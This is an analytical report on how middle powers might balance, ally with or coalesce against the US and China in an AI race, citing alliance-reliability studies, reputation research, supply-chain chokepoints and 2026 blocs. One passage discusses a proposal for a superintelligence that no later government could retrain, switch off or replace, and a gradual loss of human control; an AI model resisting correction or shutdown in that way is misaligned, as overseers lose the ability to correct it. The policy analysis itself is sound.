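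Critics of flexibility assume that a committed partner is much more dependable than an uncommitted one. Political scientists have tested the part about committed partners by counting how often allies kept their promises when war came.

Studies from the 1980s found that allies kept their wartime commitments only about 25 per cent of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of other wars breaks no promise. Sunniva Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives the example of SEATO, a Cold War alliance that included the United States and Pakistan. The treaty limited American obligations to cases of communist aggression, so it did not require the United States to help when India attacked Pakistan in 1971.

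Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked what each treaty promised, and counted the promise as kept if the ally fought beside its partner or stayed neutral as agreed. They found that allies kept 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1945. Leeds (2003) also reported a rate of about 75 per cent in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*.

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) applied a similar method to wars up to 2003 and got a much lower rate. The latest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025), uses updated data and several coding rules and is closer to the earlier figure.

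| Estimate | Period | Share of commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from the 1980s | Up to 1965 | About 25% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About two hundred years | About two thirds |

Much of the disagreement concerns the years after 1945. Storm counts 102 tests of alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, 59 before 1945 and 43 from then on. The 41 per cent figure for defence pacts matches 42 promises kept out of 102. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent, which matches six out of 43 and so appears to be the post-war rate. If so, allies kept about 61 per cent of their defence promises before 1945 and about 14 per cent afterwards. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find that alliances were less reliable after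 the Second World War, particularly those with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

Storm doubts that allies became so unreliable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as joining a war only if it loses at least 100 people in battle or sends at least 1,000 troops. Supplying weapons, bases or diplomatic support does not count. By this measure the United States has kept none of its alliance commitments since 1945, although most of those alliances survive. The data also cover only wars between states, so they omit the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its promise of mutual defence.

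A larger problem is that the most credible alliances may never be tested, because nobody attacks their members. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. Similarly, Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler argue on the website Political Violence at a Glance that democracies' alliances seem reliable less because of shared values than because of their strategic surroundings and fewer opportunities to break their word. Governments can thus look trustworthy for a long time because nothing has tempted them to abandon their allies.

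When Honduras and El Salvador fought the Football War in 1969, the United States had treaty commitments to defend both. As Storm points out, helping either would have meant fighting an ally. A pivot that promised both AI rivals unconditional support would risk the same conflict between its commitments.

These rates give only a rough idea of what a promise is worth. In the previous section's worked example, rival A gave up its dash once it put the chance that the pivot would oppose it above one third. A guarantor as reliable as the average ally in the latest estimate would easily pass that mark, but one with the post-war record that Storm's figures imply would not. The studies also do not compare allies with similar states that had promised nothing, so they cannot show how much a promise itself raises the chance of support, which is what critics of flexibility most need to know.

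### Whether a broken promise costs anything later

The critics also expect that if a government changes sides, others will later refuse to deal with it. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, noted that leaders often talk about reputation but that scholars had found little evidence of its effects. Research on crises had a selection problem, because governments choose which crises to enter partly based on what they already think of each other.

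Gibler looked instead at which pairs of states formed alliances. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new ones. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues, measured states' records as allies using data from 1816 to 2000. It found that states with a record of keeping agreements were more likely to join later alliances.

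A state with a bad record can still find allies. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, start from the puzzle that governments sometimes ally with partners they have reason to distrust. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, found that governments may demand stricter terms from a partner with a history of violations. A state that had walked out of one AI safety agreement might be able to join the next only if it posted a bond, accepted more intrusive inspections or waited years for access to sensitive results.

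In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer doubted that states acquire reputations so simply. He argued that a state gets a reputation only when observers explain its conduct by its character rather than its circumstances. He expected them to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. An ally that deserts may therefore look unreliable by nature, while one that stands firm seems to have had no choice and earns little trust. Mercer drew his evidence from crises in the decade before the First World War.

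If Mercer is right, a pivot's reputation depends on who is judging it. If South Korea stopped supplying an American company that broke a safety agreement, American officials might conclude that Koreans are disloyal. Chinese officials, who would welcome the move, might think that Seoul had merely responded to the circumstances, and they would have no reason to expect loyalty later. Other governments would judge the move by their own interests, and some might be pleased if it lowered the risk of war. A pivot would then cause resentment without earning much trust, but it would not necessarily lose every partner at once.

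His argument does not refute Gibler's or Crescenzi's results, which concern the choice of allies in general rather than judgements made during a few crises. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. In their theory, a past violation predicts future unreliability only if unreliable governments were more likely than reliable ones to commit it. If almost any government would have broken the promise in those circumstances, observers learn little from the violation. Other governments would probably forgive a pivot that left an agreement after inspectors showed that the other side was cheating, but probably not one that left because a rival offered cheaper energy.

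All this research is about governments that broke their promises. The statistical evidence therefore counts against a state that joins a safety agreement and then abandons it, but much less against a pivotal supplier that is openly uncommitted. The case against such a supplier rests on the repeated game and on the reluctance to share secrets, which both apply even if it has never betrayed anyone.

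### A published rule instead of a fixed side

Defenders of balancing reply that an actor can be predictable without always supporting the same rival. A chip-producing state could announce that it will supply any power that keeps to agreed safety limits and cut off any power that breaks them. Nobody would know which rival the state would oppose next year, but each rival could predict how the state would respond to its conduct.

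Such a rule would reverse the pivot's effect in the repeated game. A party that cheated could no longer turn to the pivot for help and would lose whatever the pivot already supplied. If this reduced its payoff after discovery from 1 to 0, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. An agreement backed by the pivot could then survive between parties too impatient to keep it on their own.

The pivot could also use Fearon's methods without choosing a side. Its parliament could write the rule into law, tying the government's hands by holding it to a standard of conduct. The government could sink costs by paying in advance for emergency support to its chipmakers, to show it was ready to lose either customer.

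But a strict rule makes the pivot a guarantor, without the ambiguity that Crawford valued. If the limit is precise, each rival knows how far it can go without consequences. A power that expects the pivot to cut it off one day, fairly or not, will also hesitate to describe its defences to the pivot. So the reply is convincing on supplies and outside options, but much less convincing on secrets.

### When firm blocs drag their members along

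Balancers also argue that loyalty has its own dangers. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, 1990) builds on Kenneth Waltz's account of two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. States may chain themselves to reckless allies, as before 1914, or leave others to stop a dangerous state, as in the 1930s.

Before the First World War, Germany could not let Austria-Hungary fight alone, because losing its partner would have isolated it in the middle of Europe. Russia likewise could not stand by while Germany defeated France. Neither could have restrained a reckless ally by threatening to stay out, because the ally's defeat would have crippled the state making the threat. In the 1930s, by contrast, France looked to Britain to take the lead against Hitler, and some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would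 check or exhaust each other.

Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to beliefs about warfare. Before 1914, governments thought the attacker had the advantage, so an ally might collapse quickly and they had to join in at once. Before 1939, they thought the defender had the advantage, so they could safely wait and let others bear the burden. Both beliefs were mistaken, and Christensen and Snyder trace them to relations between soldiers and civilian leaders and to the lessons of earlier wars.

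Governments that believe the first power to build superintelligence will win everything are thinking somewhat like the leaders of 1914. If a bloc shared that belief, its members might feel obliged to follow their leader into sabotage or a reckless acceleration, because they would see its defeat as their own. An uncommitted state could refuse. But if the uncommitted states believed that a laggard could always catch up, they might repeat the mistake of the 1930s, with South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands each waiting for another to stop selling to a state dashing for superintelligence. The historical comparison is therefore a reason for caution about several pivotal states acting separately, as well as about rigid blocs.

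Waltz also thought that a world of two superpowers avoids both dangers, because neither depends on its smaller allies for survival. That weakens the comparison between 1914 and a race between the United States and China. However, both powers depend on smaller states for parts of the AI supply chain. Washington might fear losing Taiwan's chip factories much as Berlin feared losing Austria-Hungary.

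People disagree about how often alliances drag their members into war. War on the Rocks describes a growing group of scholars who regard American alliances as "transmission belts for war", while American political leaders almost uniformly support those commitments. The treaties leave members some room to stay out of a war. According to Storm, President Eisenhower avoided commitments that would bind the United States too tightly, and almost all its bilateral defence treaties require only that each party "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitution. An AI bloc could adopt similar wording so that no member had to follow another into a dash, but its members would then have more reason to fear abandonment.

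## The case for committing to one rival or to a bloc of middle powers

An actor can also win trust by giving up its freedom to change sides. Some writers advise middle powers to join one rival, usually the United States, and to negotiate the terms while that rival still needs them. Others want middle powers to commit to one another and resist any power that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

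### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, sets out a plan for middle powers to join the American side. He works at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, after which the United States might produce nearly all of the world's economic output. But he is unsure whether it would beat China to superintelligence or in the industrial growth that followed. Until that is settled, the United States needs help, and Davidson thinks democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should ask for something in return for theirs.

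In the first stage of the Forethought plan, middle powers would ask for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they would host data centres, invest in American developers and support American foreign policy. They would also build factories, robots and power plants. AI creates little wealth without these assets, and most of them are outside the United States. If the owners of these assets keep much of the gain from AI, access to the best systems might be enough to keep middle powers strong indefinitely.

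The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown. If the United States refused, they would demand that it build superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson argues optimistically that the United States would give up little by agreeing, because it has little desire to seize other countries and would gain their cooperation.

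Davidson's pessimistic argument is at least as strong. The guarantee binds only if no later American government could retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or bomb the computers it runs on, so the United States would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. Inspectors would have to judge whether the system could withstand every American attempt to overrule it, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. He thinks the handover is more likely to be gradual and that there would be no clear moment when people lost the ability to take back control.

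Davidson's plan also stops short of full commitment, since middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused adequate access. They would use their freedom to switch for their own benefit rather than to restrain both rivals. One commenter feared that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would lead to chaos. Another thought middle powers would do better to fight for a long ban on AGI.

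Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a purer form of commitment, in which a state adopts one superpower's technology throughout in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The state gives up the rival bloc's technology and markets, may have to accept standards it dislikes, and has few options if its patron's priorities change. Chatham House therefore recommends that the state agree written terms for when either side may suspend the arrangement, and have enough domestic expertise to leave if conditions deteriorate.

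The main example of committing to one rival is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build data centres. Chatham House says the country used its capital and energy to win substantial concessions. But Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told a podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that merely persuading Washington to allow chip exports to the Emirates had been a stretch, so the country could not ask for much more.

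### What guaranteed access has been worth

Britain's experience suggests that a patron will reopen a bargain when it wants something else. Leicht describes a US-British technology agreement covering data centres. In December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed away from its British Stargate project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

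Access to the strongest systems has also been selective. When Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, it offered the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. The American government also had access.

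Washington went further in June 2026, when an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, said that Wired had linked the directive partly to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China. If so, South Korea came under suspicion despite being a treaty ally.

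Leicht proposes that countries respond to these risks by making deals with developers instead of the American government. A country would offer, say, a gigawatt of computing capacity within one to two years, and the developer would promise to offer the same models there as in the United States. The developer would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country. Leicht considers the Fable episode a red herring because Americans and foreigners alike lost access during the suspension. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The directive singled out foreigners, which is the kind of restriction such a deal is meant to prevent.

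### Whether a clear lead is safer than a close race

Davidson mainly wants to protect the middle powers, but other advocates of joining the United States think a clear democratic lead would make AI development safer for everyone. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the greatest danger comes from a tight race in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get superintelligence first. He says a comfortable lead would give the democracies time to correct mistakes.

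Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an "entente" of democracies with a similar aim. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* explains that the members would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported their strategy. This offer might eventually persuade autocracies to stop competing. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic also called for attention to "the need for democracies to keep the lead".

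A middle power can strengthen the entente by joining it or weaken it by selling to both sides. If Aschenbrenner is right that close races are more dangerous, a balancer that helps whichever power is behind adds to the danger by keeping the race close. This is a serious objection to balancing, but a weaker one to a pivot that only stops supplying a dasher and keeps the supplies at home.

However, a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. American developers compete with each other as well as with China, so a two-year lead over China could still leave the leading laboratory only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing for superintelligence risks war between great powers if the race's own assumptions are right, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states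 put survival first. The paper also argues that a race would increase the danger of losing control of the technology and would undermine liberal democracy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and says that it harms American security too.

A visible lead could also make an attack more likely. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al.) considers a race in which each side can see how far the other has got. At some point the trailing power realises it will lose everything unless it acts, and attacks the leader's AI programme. The entente may therefore improve race stability, by letting the leader slow down, at the expense of crisis stability. Middle powers that joined the leader would bring the trailing power to that point sooner and might host some of the targets.

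### When the patron no longer needs its partners

A middle power that allies with a superpower and hopes it wins is making what Amadori and co-authors call the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war along the way. Even then, the middle power would depend on the superpower's goodwill, because it would have no means of resisting violations of its sovereignty.

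The wager looks worse when the probabilities of its conditions are multiplied together. Suppose a government gives its patron a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence first. If the patron does, the government gives it a 70 per cent chance of keeping control, then an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a major war, and then a 70 per cent chance of honouring its promises. The wager has about a 24 per cent chance of success. If the government's help raised the patron's chance of building superintelligence first to 70 per cent, the overall chance would rise only to about 27 per cent. If the extra speed also cut the chance of keeping control to 60 per cent, the overall chance would return to about 24 per cent.

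The patron's promise is weak because the middle power delivers its side of the bargain first. Suppose the United States gains 10 a year from South Korean chips and loses 4 by giving South Korea equal access to AI. It then benefits from keeping the bargain. If American factories later reduce the value of those chips to 3, the United States benefits from breaking the bargain, and South Korea cannot recover the chips it has already delivered. Davidson recognises this problem and advises middle powers to press their demands constantly, since they will have less leverage the longer they wait.

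He also suggests giving allies "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. This would restore a penalty for breaking the promise, but it would be dangerous. An American government would have strong reason to disable the switches in secret, and a false report that it was doing so might prompt an ally to use them. Using them would mean attacking the most powerful state in the world, and it seems doubtful that many governments would dare to, or that Washington would believe they would.

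Chatham House's advice to preserve an exit is less drastic, but a patron may object to its ally keeping one. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union (EU), according to Brookings. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation that one signatory, Kazakhstan, had also joined, but the wording was broad enough to cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

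How soon a patron stops needing its partners depends mostly on how AI develops. Amadori and co-authors assume that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power would then have to trust a government that needs nothing from it. Amadori and co-authors accept that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before that point. In that case, Davidson's hope for a lasting role for factories and expertise is more plausible, and joining one side would carry the same kind of abandonment risk as an ordinary alliance.

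### A coalition to deter superintelligence

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens conclude that middle powers should stop relying on a patron and form a coalition to deter anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept inspections and restrictions and press other states to do the same. For the inspections, Amadori and colleagues point to articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That agreement starts with the United States and China, neither of which would be in the coalition at the start.

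The coalition would define red lines in AI research and attach a response to each. From the beginning, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying some AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten their export controls and then impose targeted sanctions. If it continued, they would impose a broad embargo and complete economic isolation. The agreement would let members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

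All members of the bloc would take each step together, so outsiders would know what to expect and a superpower could not direct its retaliation at whichever state acted first. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Governments could therefore sign early without facing a superpower alone.

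A coalition of rich democracies that trust each other could not activate the agreement on its own, because it would not meet the population requirement. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand together have just under 10 per cent of the world's people. Adding India would take them comfortably past 20 per cent, but without India they would need many poorer countries to join.

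The four proponents hope that trade restrictions will make membership more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, a superpower could badly damage its rival by joining, which might lead both to cooperate instead of race. But they expect economic pressure to become less effective as superintelligence gets closer, since a government that anticipates total victory may accept enormous temporary losses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The middle powers hold only part of that supply, which may or may not be enough.

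### Pooling capability without making threats

Others want middle powers to develop AI together without trying to stop anyone else. In *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share research, computing facilities and the benefits of AI. Its starting point is that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while everyone else released 13. The club would leave regulation until later because most of these governments currently care more about innovation.

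Liu, in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026), prefers small groups of countries built around particular technologies. Liu's examples include photonic technology for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different parts. No country can do without the others, so none has much to gain by coercing them. Liu calls this balanced interdependence and expects it to deter superpowers as well. The claim about superpowers needs more support, because a superpower that can replace the product loses little by offending the group.

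Brookings similarly recommends that middle powers share large training runs and computing capacity while each keeps control of how it uses AI. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on systems for hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the technology. Brookings advises them against using their supplies of chips and machines as leverage, but still expects Washington to react, perhaps by adding conditions to sales of advanced processors.

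Leicht estimates that a much larger project, a frontier model built jointly by middle powers, would cost about $500 billion over four years. It would need roughly three million advanced American chips and, at first, access to American coding tools. To stop members from defecting, each country would pay its share on the first day and could not get it back. This would protect the budget, but a country could still leave for a better American offer, since its money would be gone either way. Leicht expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to stay out at first because they still hope for good bilateral deals, and he doubts the project will happen at all.

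These pooling plans require less of their members than the coalition does, so they are easier to start. But they would do little to keep the United States or China from racing ahead. A successful plan might even speed up the race by adding a third competitor, although its members would depend less on either power and so be freer to object.

### Leicht's objections to the coalition

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the coalition plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence superpowers, but argues that these requirements show why it cannot work. The plan gives governments no way to back down partway through, rewards any member that leaves, and requires countries with very different politics to stay together under pressure. A government that joined would be risking its relationship with the United States, with no limit on how much it could lose.

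The rewards for leaving are probably the hardest of these problems. Suppose a member values preventing superintelligence at 100 and thinks its departure would reduce the coalition's chance of success by five percentage points. Staying is then worth 5 to it. If Washington offers a trade deal worth 8, the member does better by leaving unless it faces a penalty of more than 3. For a chokepoint state whose departure would reduce the chance by 40 points, staying is worth 40, but Washington would also offer it much more to leave.

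Amadori answered a similar criticism from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum. He agreed that the first version of the plan did not deal with American pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But he relies more on conviction, arguing that leaders would be difficult to bribe if they believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence is the end of their own state. In the example, a government that valued prevention at 200 would refuse the deal even with no penalty for defecting.

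This reply holds for governments with such beliefs, but few have them today. Penalties are also limited, because they work only if the remaining members impose them, and after a large member has left, the others may prefer to follow it. Amadori admitted that he would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its threats. He hopes economic measures would at least slow the superpowers while members prepared military deterrence.

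MIRI's *The Coalition* offers some historical encouragement about mixed membership. It lists enemies who later fought on the same side, including Russia and Japan, who did so in the First World War nine years after their own war ended. In most of these cases, a common enemy was already fighting the members or threatening them directly. The danger from a superintelligence project would be more disputed, and many coalition members would be paying customers of the companies involved.

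Leicht's other objection is about national interest. He thinks overstretched governments will not sacrifice money and influence for a global mission, and that Americans would resent foreign attempts to regulate their companies. He would rather see middle powers import frontier AI and protect themselves against its misuse. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can even lead the race to adapt it to their own economies. The coalition's proponents reply that preventing extinction or permanent domination by a superpower is itself a national interest, so the disagreement is partly about how likely those outcomes are. Leicht concedes that states with strong positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage and might use it if advanced AI hurt them badly enough, though he calls using it economically suicidal.

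### How a rule-bound bloc differs from a single pivot

A single pivot decides whom to support when the time comes, so both rivals can try to influence the decision. If South Korea were considering a cut-off, the dasher could offer it cheap energy or free access to its models, and the opponent could offer more. Davidson's plan is open about trading support for access to frontier AI. Members of a coalition would instead agree on the response before knowing which power would cross the red line. A member that accepted an offer to ignore the breach would be breaking the agreement, and other governments would know it.

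A bloc of middle powers can threaten the United States and China equally without offering to support either. If one made a dash for AI dominance, the bloc would cut off its supplies without redirecting them to the other, which would face the same rules. In exchange, the bloc gives up ambiguity about how it would respond and becomes a guarantor of those rules.

A bloc could be harder to replace than one supplier, because a dasher would have fewer alternatives if the makers of memory chips, advanced processors and chipmaking machines all acted together. But the dasher might need only one of them to give way. If a cut-off works only when five states all take part, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five act is about 33 per cent. That is just short of the one third needed to deter rival A in the worked example of balancing. If each state's chance were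 90 per cent, the combined chance would be about 59 per cent.

In reality their decisions would not be independent, because each government would be more willing to act if it expected the others to, and more tempted to leave if it expected them to give way. A binding rule with an automatic trigger is meant to assure each government that the others will act, though parliaments could still refuse to apply it when the drawbacks became clear. A published threshold also gives the rivals a warning. A power close to superintelligence might accelerate, or pressure likely members, before enough of them had signed for the agreement to take effect.

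## Whether any state in the middle has enough weight

Balancers, committed allies and bloc members all bargain with their ability to affect who wins. A state without that ability can still look after its own interests, but neither rival has to change course to accommodate it. Game theorists can measure this ability in committees, and their calculations show that an actor in the middle can lose it suddenly.

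### An index of pivotal power

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the Shapley–Shubik index in 1954 for committees whose members have unequal numbers of votes. If the members join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's score is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

If three members have 5, 4 and 2 votes, a majority is 6 of the 11 votes. No member can win alone, but any two can win together, so whoever joins second is pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders of joining, so each has one third of the power despite their different numbers of votes.

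If the leader grows to 7 votes, the total is 13 and a majority is 7. The leader can then win alone, while the other two have 6 votes together and cannot win without it. The leader is pivotal in all six orders, so the others' power falls from one third each to zero, although neither has lost a vote.

If the two largest members are rivals who refuse to work together, the small member does even better at first. With 5, 4 and 2 votes, it belongs to both pairs that can still win, and it is pivotal in four of the six orders. That advantage also disappears when the leader reaches 7. A pivot can therefore go from having most of the power to having none because another country grows. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that automated AI research will widen the leader's advantage, which could have the same effect.

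Unlike votes, AI capabilities cannot simply be added together. A surplus of memory chips cannot make up for a shortage of processors, and ten mediocre models do not amount to one frontier model. Since each part of the supply chain needs the others, a supplier's weight depends on how easily others can replace it, and even a small supplier can matter enormously if the rest of the chain cannot function without it.

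The index can capture some of this. Suppose making a frontier chip takes a designer, a maker of chip-printing machines and a factory. If there is only one of each, all three have to take part, and each has one third of the power whatever its size. If a second factory learns to do the same work, each factory's share falls to one twelfth, while the designer and the machine maker rise to five twelfths each. A rival can therefore escape a chokepoint by finding or building another supplier, without having to outgrow the one it has.

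Even this version leaves out time. A committee knows what majority it needs and votes on a set day, but nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive, and a supplier's refusal may take months to have an effect.

### What middle powers could withhold

The United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to ECFR. Other states therefore carry weight mostly as suppliers of what goes into those computers and as buyers of the results. Chatham House advises middle powers with existing industrial strengths to concentrate on one segment of the supply chain and become indispensable there. The times in the following table are rough estimates, and a rival with large stockpiles could hold out longer.

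| Leverage | Main holders | When a cut-off would hurt | When a rival could replace it | Freedom to use it on both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands | Months or years | Probably many years | Low |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Months | Years | Very low |
| Memory | South Korea | Weeks or months | Partly within months, fully in years | Moderate |
| Capital | Gulf states | Months | Weeks or months for large companies | Fairly high |
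| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Kazakhstan | Hours or days | A year or more | Low for sites with American chips |
| Markets | European Union, India, Japan | Months or years | Slowly and in part | Fairly high |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips, so it would be the hardest supplier to replace. But factories can keep using the machines they have, so refusing to service those would hurt sooner than refusing to sell new ones. The Netherlands has never licensed its extreme ultraviolet machines for export to China, so it can threaten Beijing only with the loss of maintenance and older types of machine. A threat against the United States would run into American law because, as Brookings points out, Commerce Department rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build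 with American technology.

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt still regard the company as irreplaceable, according to a Chinese account of the essay (虎嗅网, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026). If Taiwan stopped supplying processors, its customers would suffer as their stocks ran down, and a new factory takes years to build. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, which claims the island, so it could hardly threaten the United States, and China would not believe that Taiwan might help it.

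South Korea comes closer to having leverage over both powers, since companies in both countries buy its memory chips. Advanced AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage would soon delay production of new processors. The American company Micron also makes this memory, which gives the United States some protection. Seoul's main difficulty is that if it threatened Washington, it could lose the American waivers for Korean factories in China, and with them some of its influence in Beijing.

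The Gulf states are freer to move their money, but large American companies could do without it. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* reports that Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Private investment in American AI approached $286 billion that year, and Brookings puts the expected capital spending of five American companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion. A Gulf boycott might hurt a start-up that was raising money, but it would have little effect on Amazon or Microsoft.

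Countries that control electricity have more influence over the United States than over China. According to Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, America has the best chips but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of power but lacks the most advanced chips. A host country could switch off an American data centre within hours, and its owner might need a year or more to replace it. But the host could not lawfully offer the same chips to China. In November 2026, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, Washington closed a loophole that had let Chinese laboratories remotely use advanced American chips in other countries. Alibaba, for example, had rented computing power from an operator in Singapore.

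Middle powers with large markets can most easily put pressure on either rival by threatening to buy elsewhere. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, although most of that has nothing to do with AI. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers build enough technology together to credibly threaten to switch suppliers. If the United States restricted access, they could turn to European-designed chips or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so switching might in practice move them closer to China. Lost sales would also take a long time to interrupt a rival's dash to get ahead in AI.

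The states with the strongest leverage therefore depend on American protection or technology, while those freer to deal with both rivals mostly hold things the rivals can replace. This is a serious problem for balancing, which requires both leverage and the freedom to deal with either side. South Korea has the best mixture of the two, but even it would risk an alliance and a large part of its export income.

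The rivals have chokepoints of their own. According to the Atlantic Council article, the decisive one is legal control of the companies that own frontier models, because a government with authority over the company has authority over the model wherever it runs. China also dominates the refining of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. A country that mines these minerals may still need Chinese refineries before it can supply anyone else.

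### The two blocs of 2026

Washington and Beijing have both been organising other countries into groups. The American one, Pax Silica, started in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as partners, and had 26 signatories by November 2026. It aims to protect AI supply chains from countries that might use their position in them to coerce others. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) wants a larger role for developing countries in governing AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had 38 members by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam.

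Pax Silica has fewer members than WAICO but controls more of the chokepoints. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed the American declaration. China's partners can give it customers, minerals and votes in international bodies, but they can't supply the advanced chips it lacks.

In November 2026 the United States drew nine countries into closer cooperation on AI through the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The ten signatories said they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry uses.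 The declaration, part of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), also provides for working groups to carry out these aims.

South Korea, Singapore and India, which Tran described as brokers between the powers, all signed Pax Silica. This suggests that states with room for manoeuvre would rather be inside an American supply chain than outside it. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, so signing it does not commit them to the American side in a crisis.

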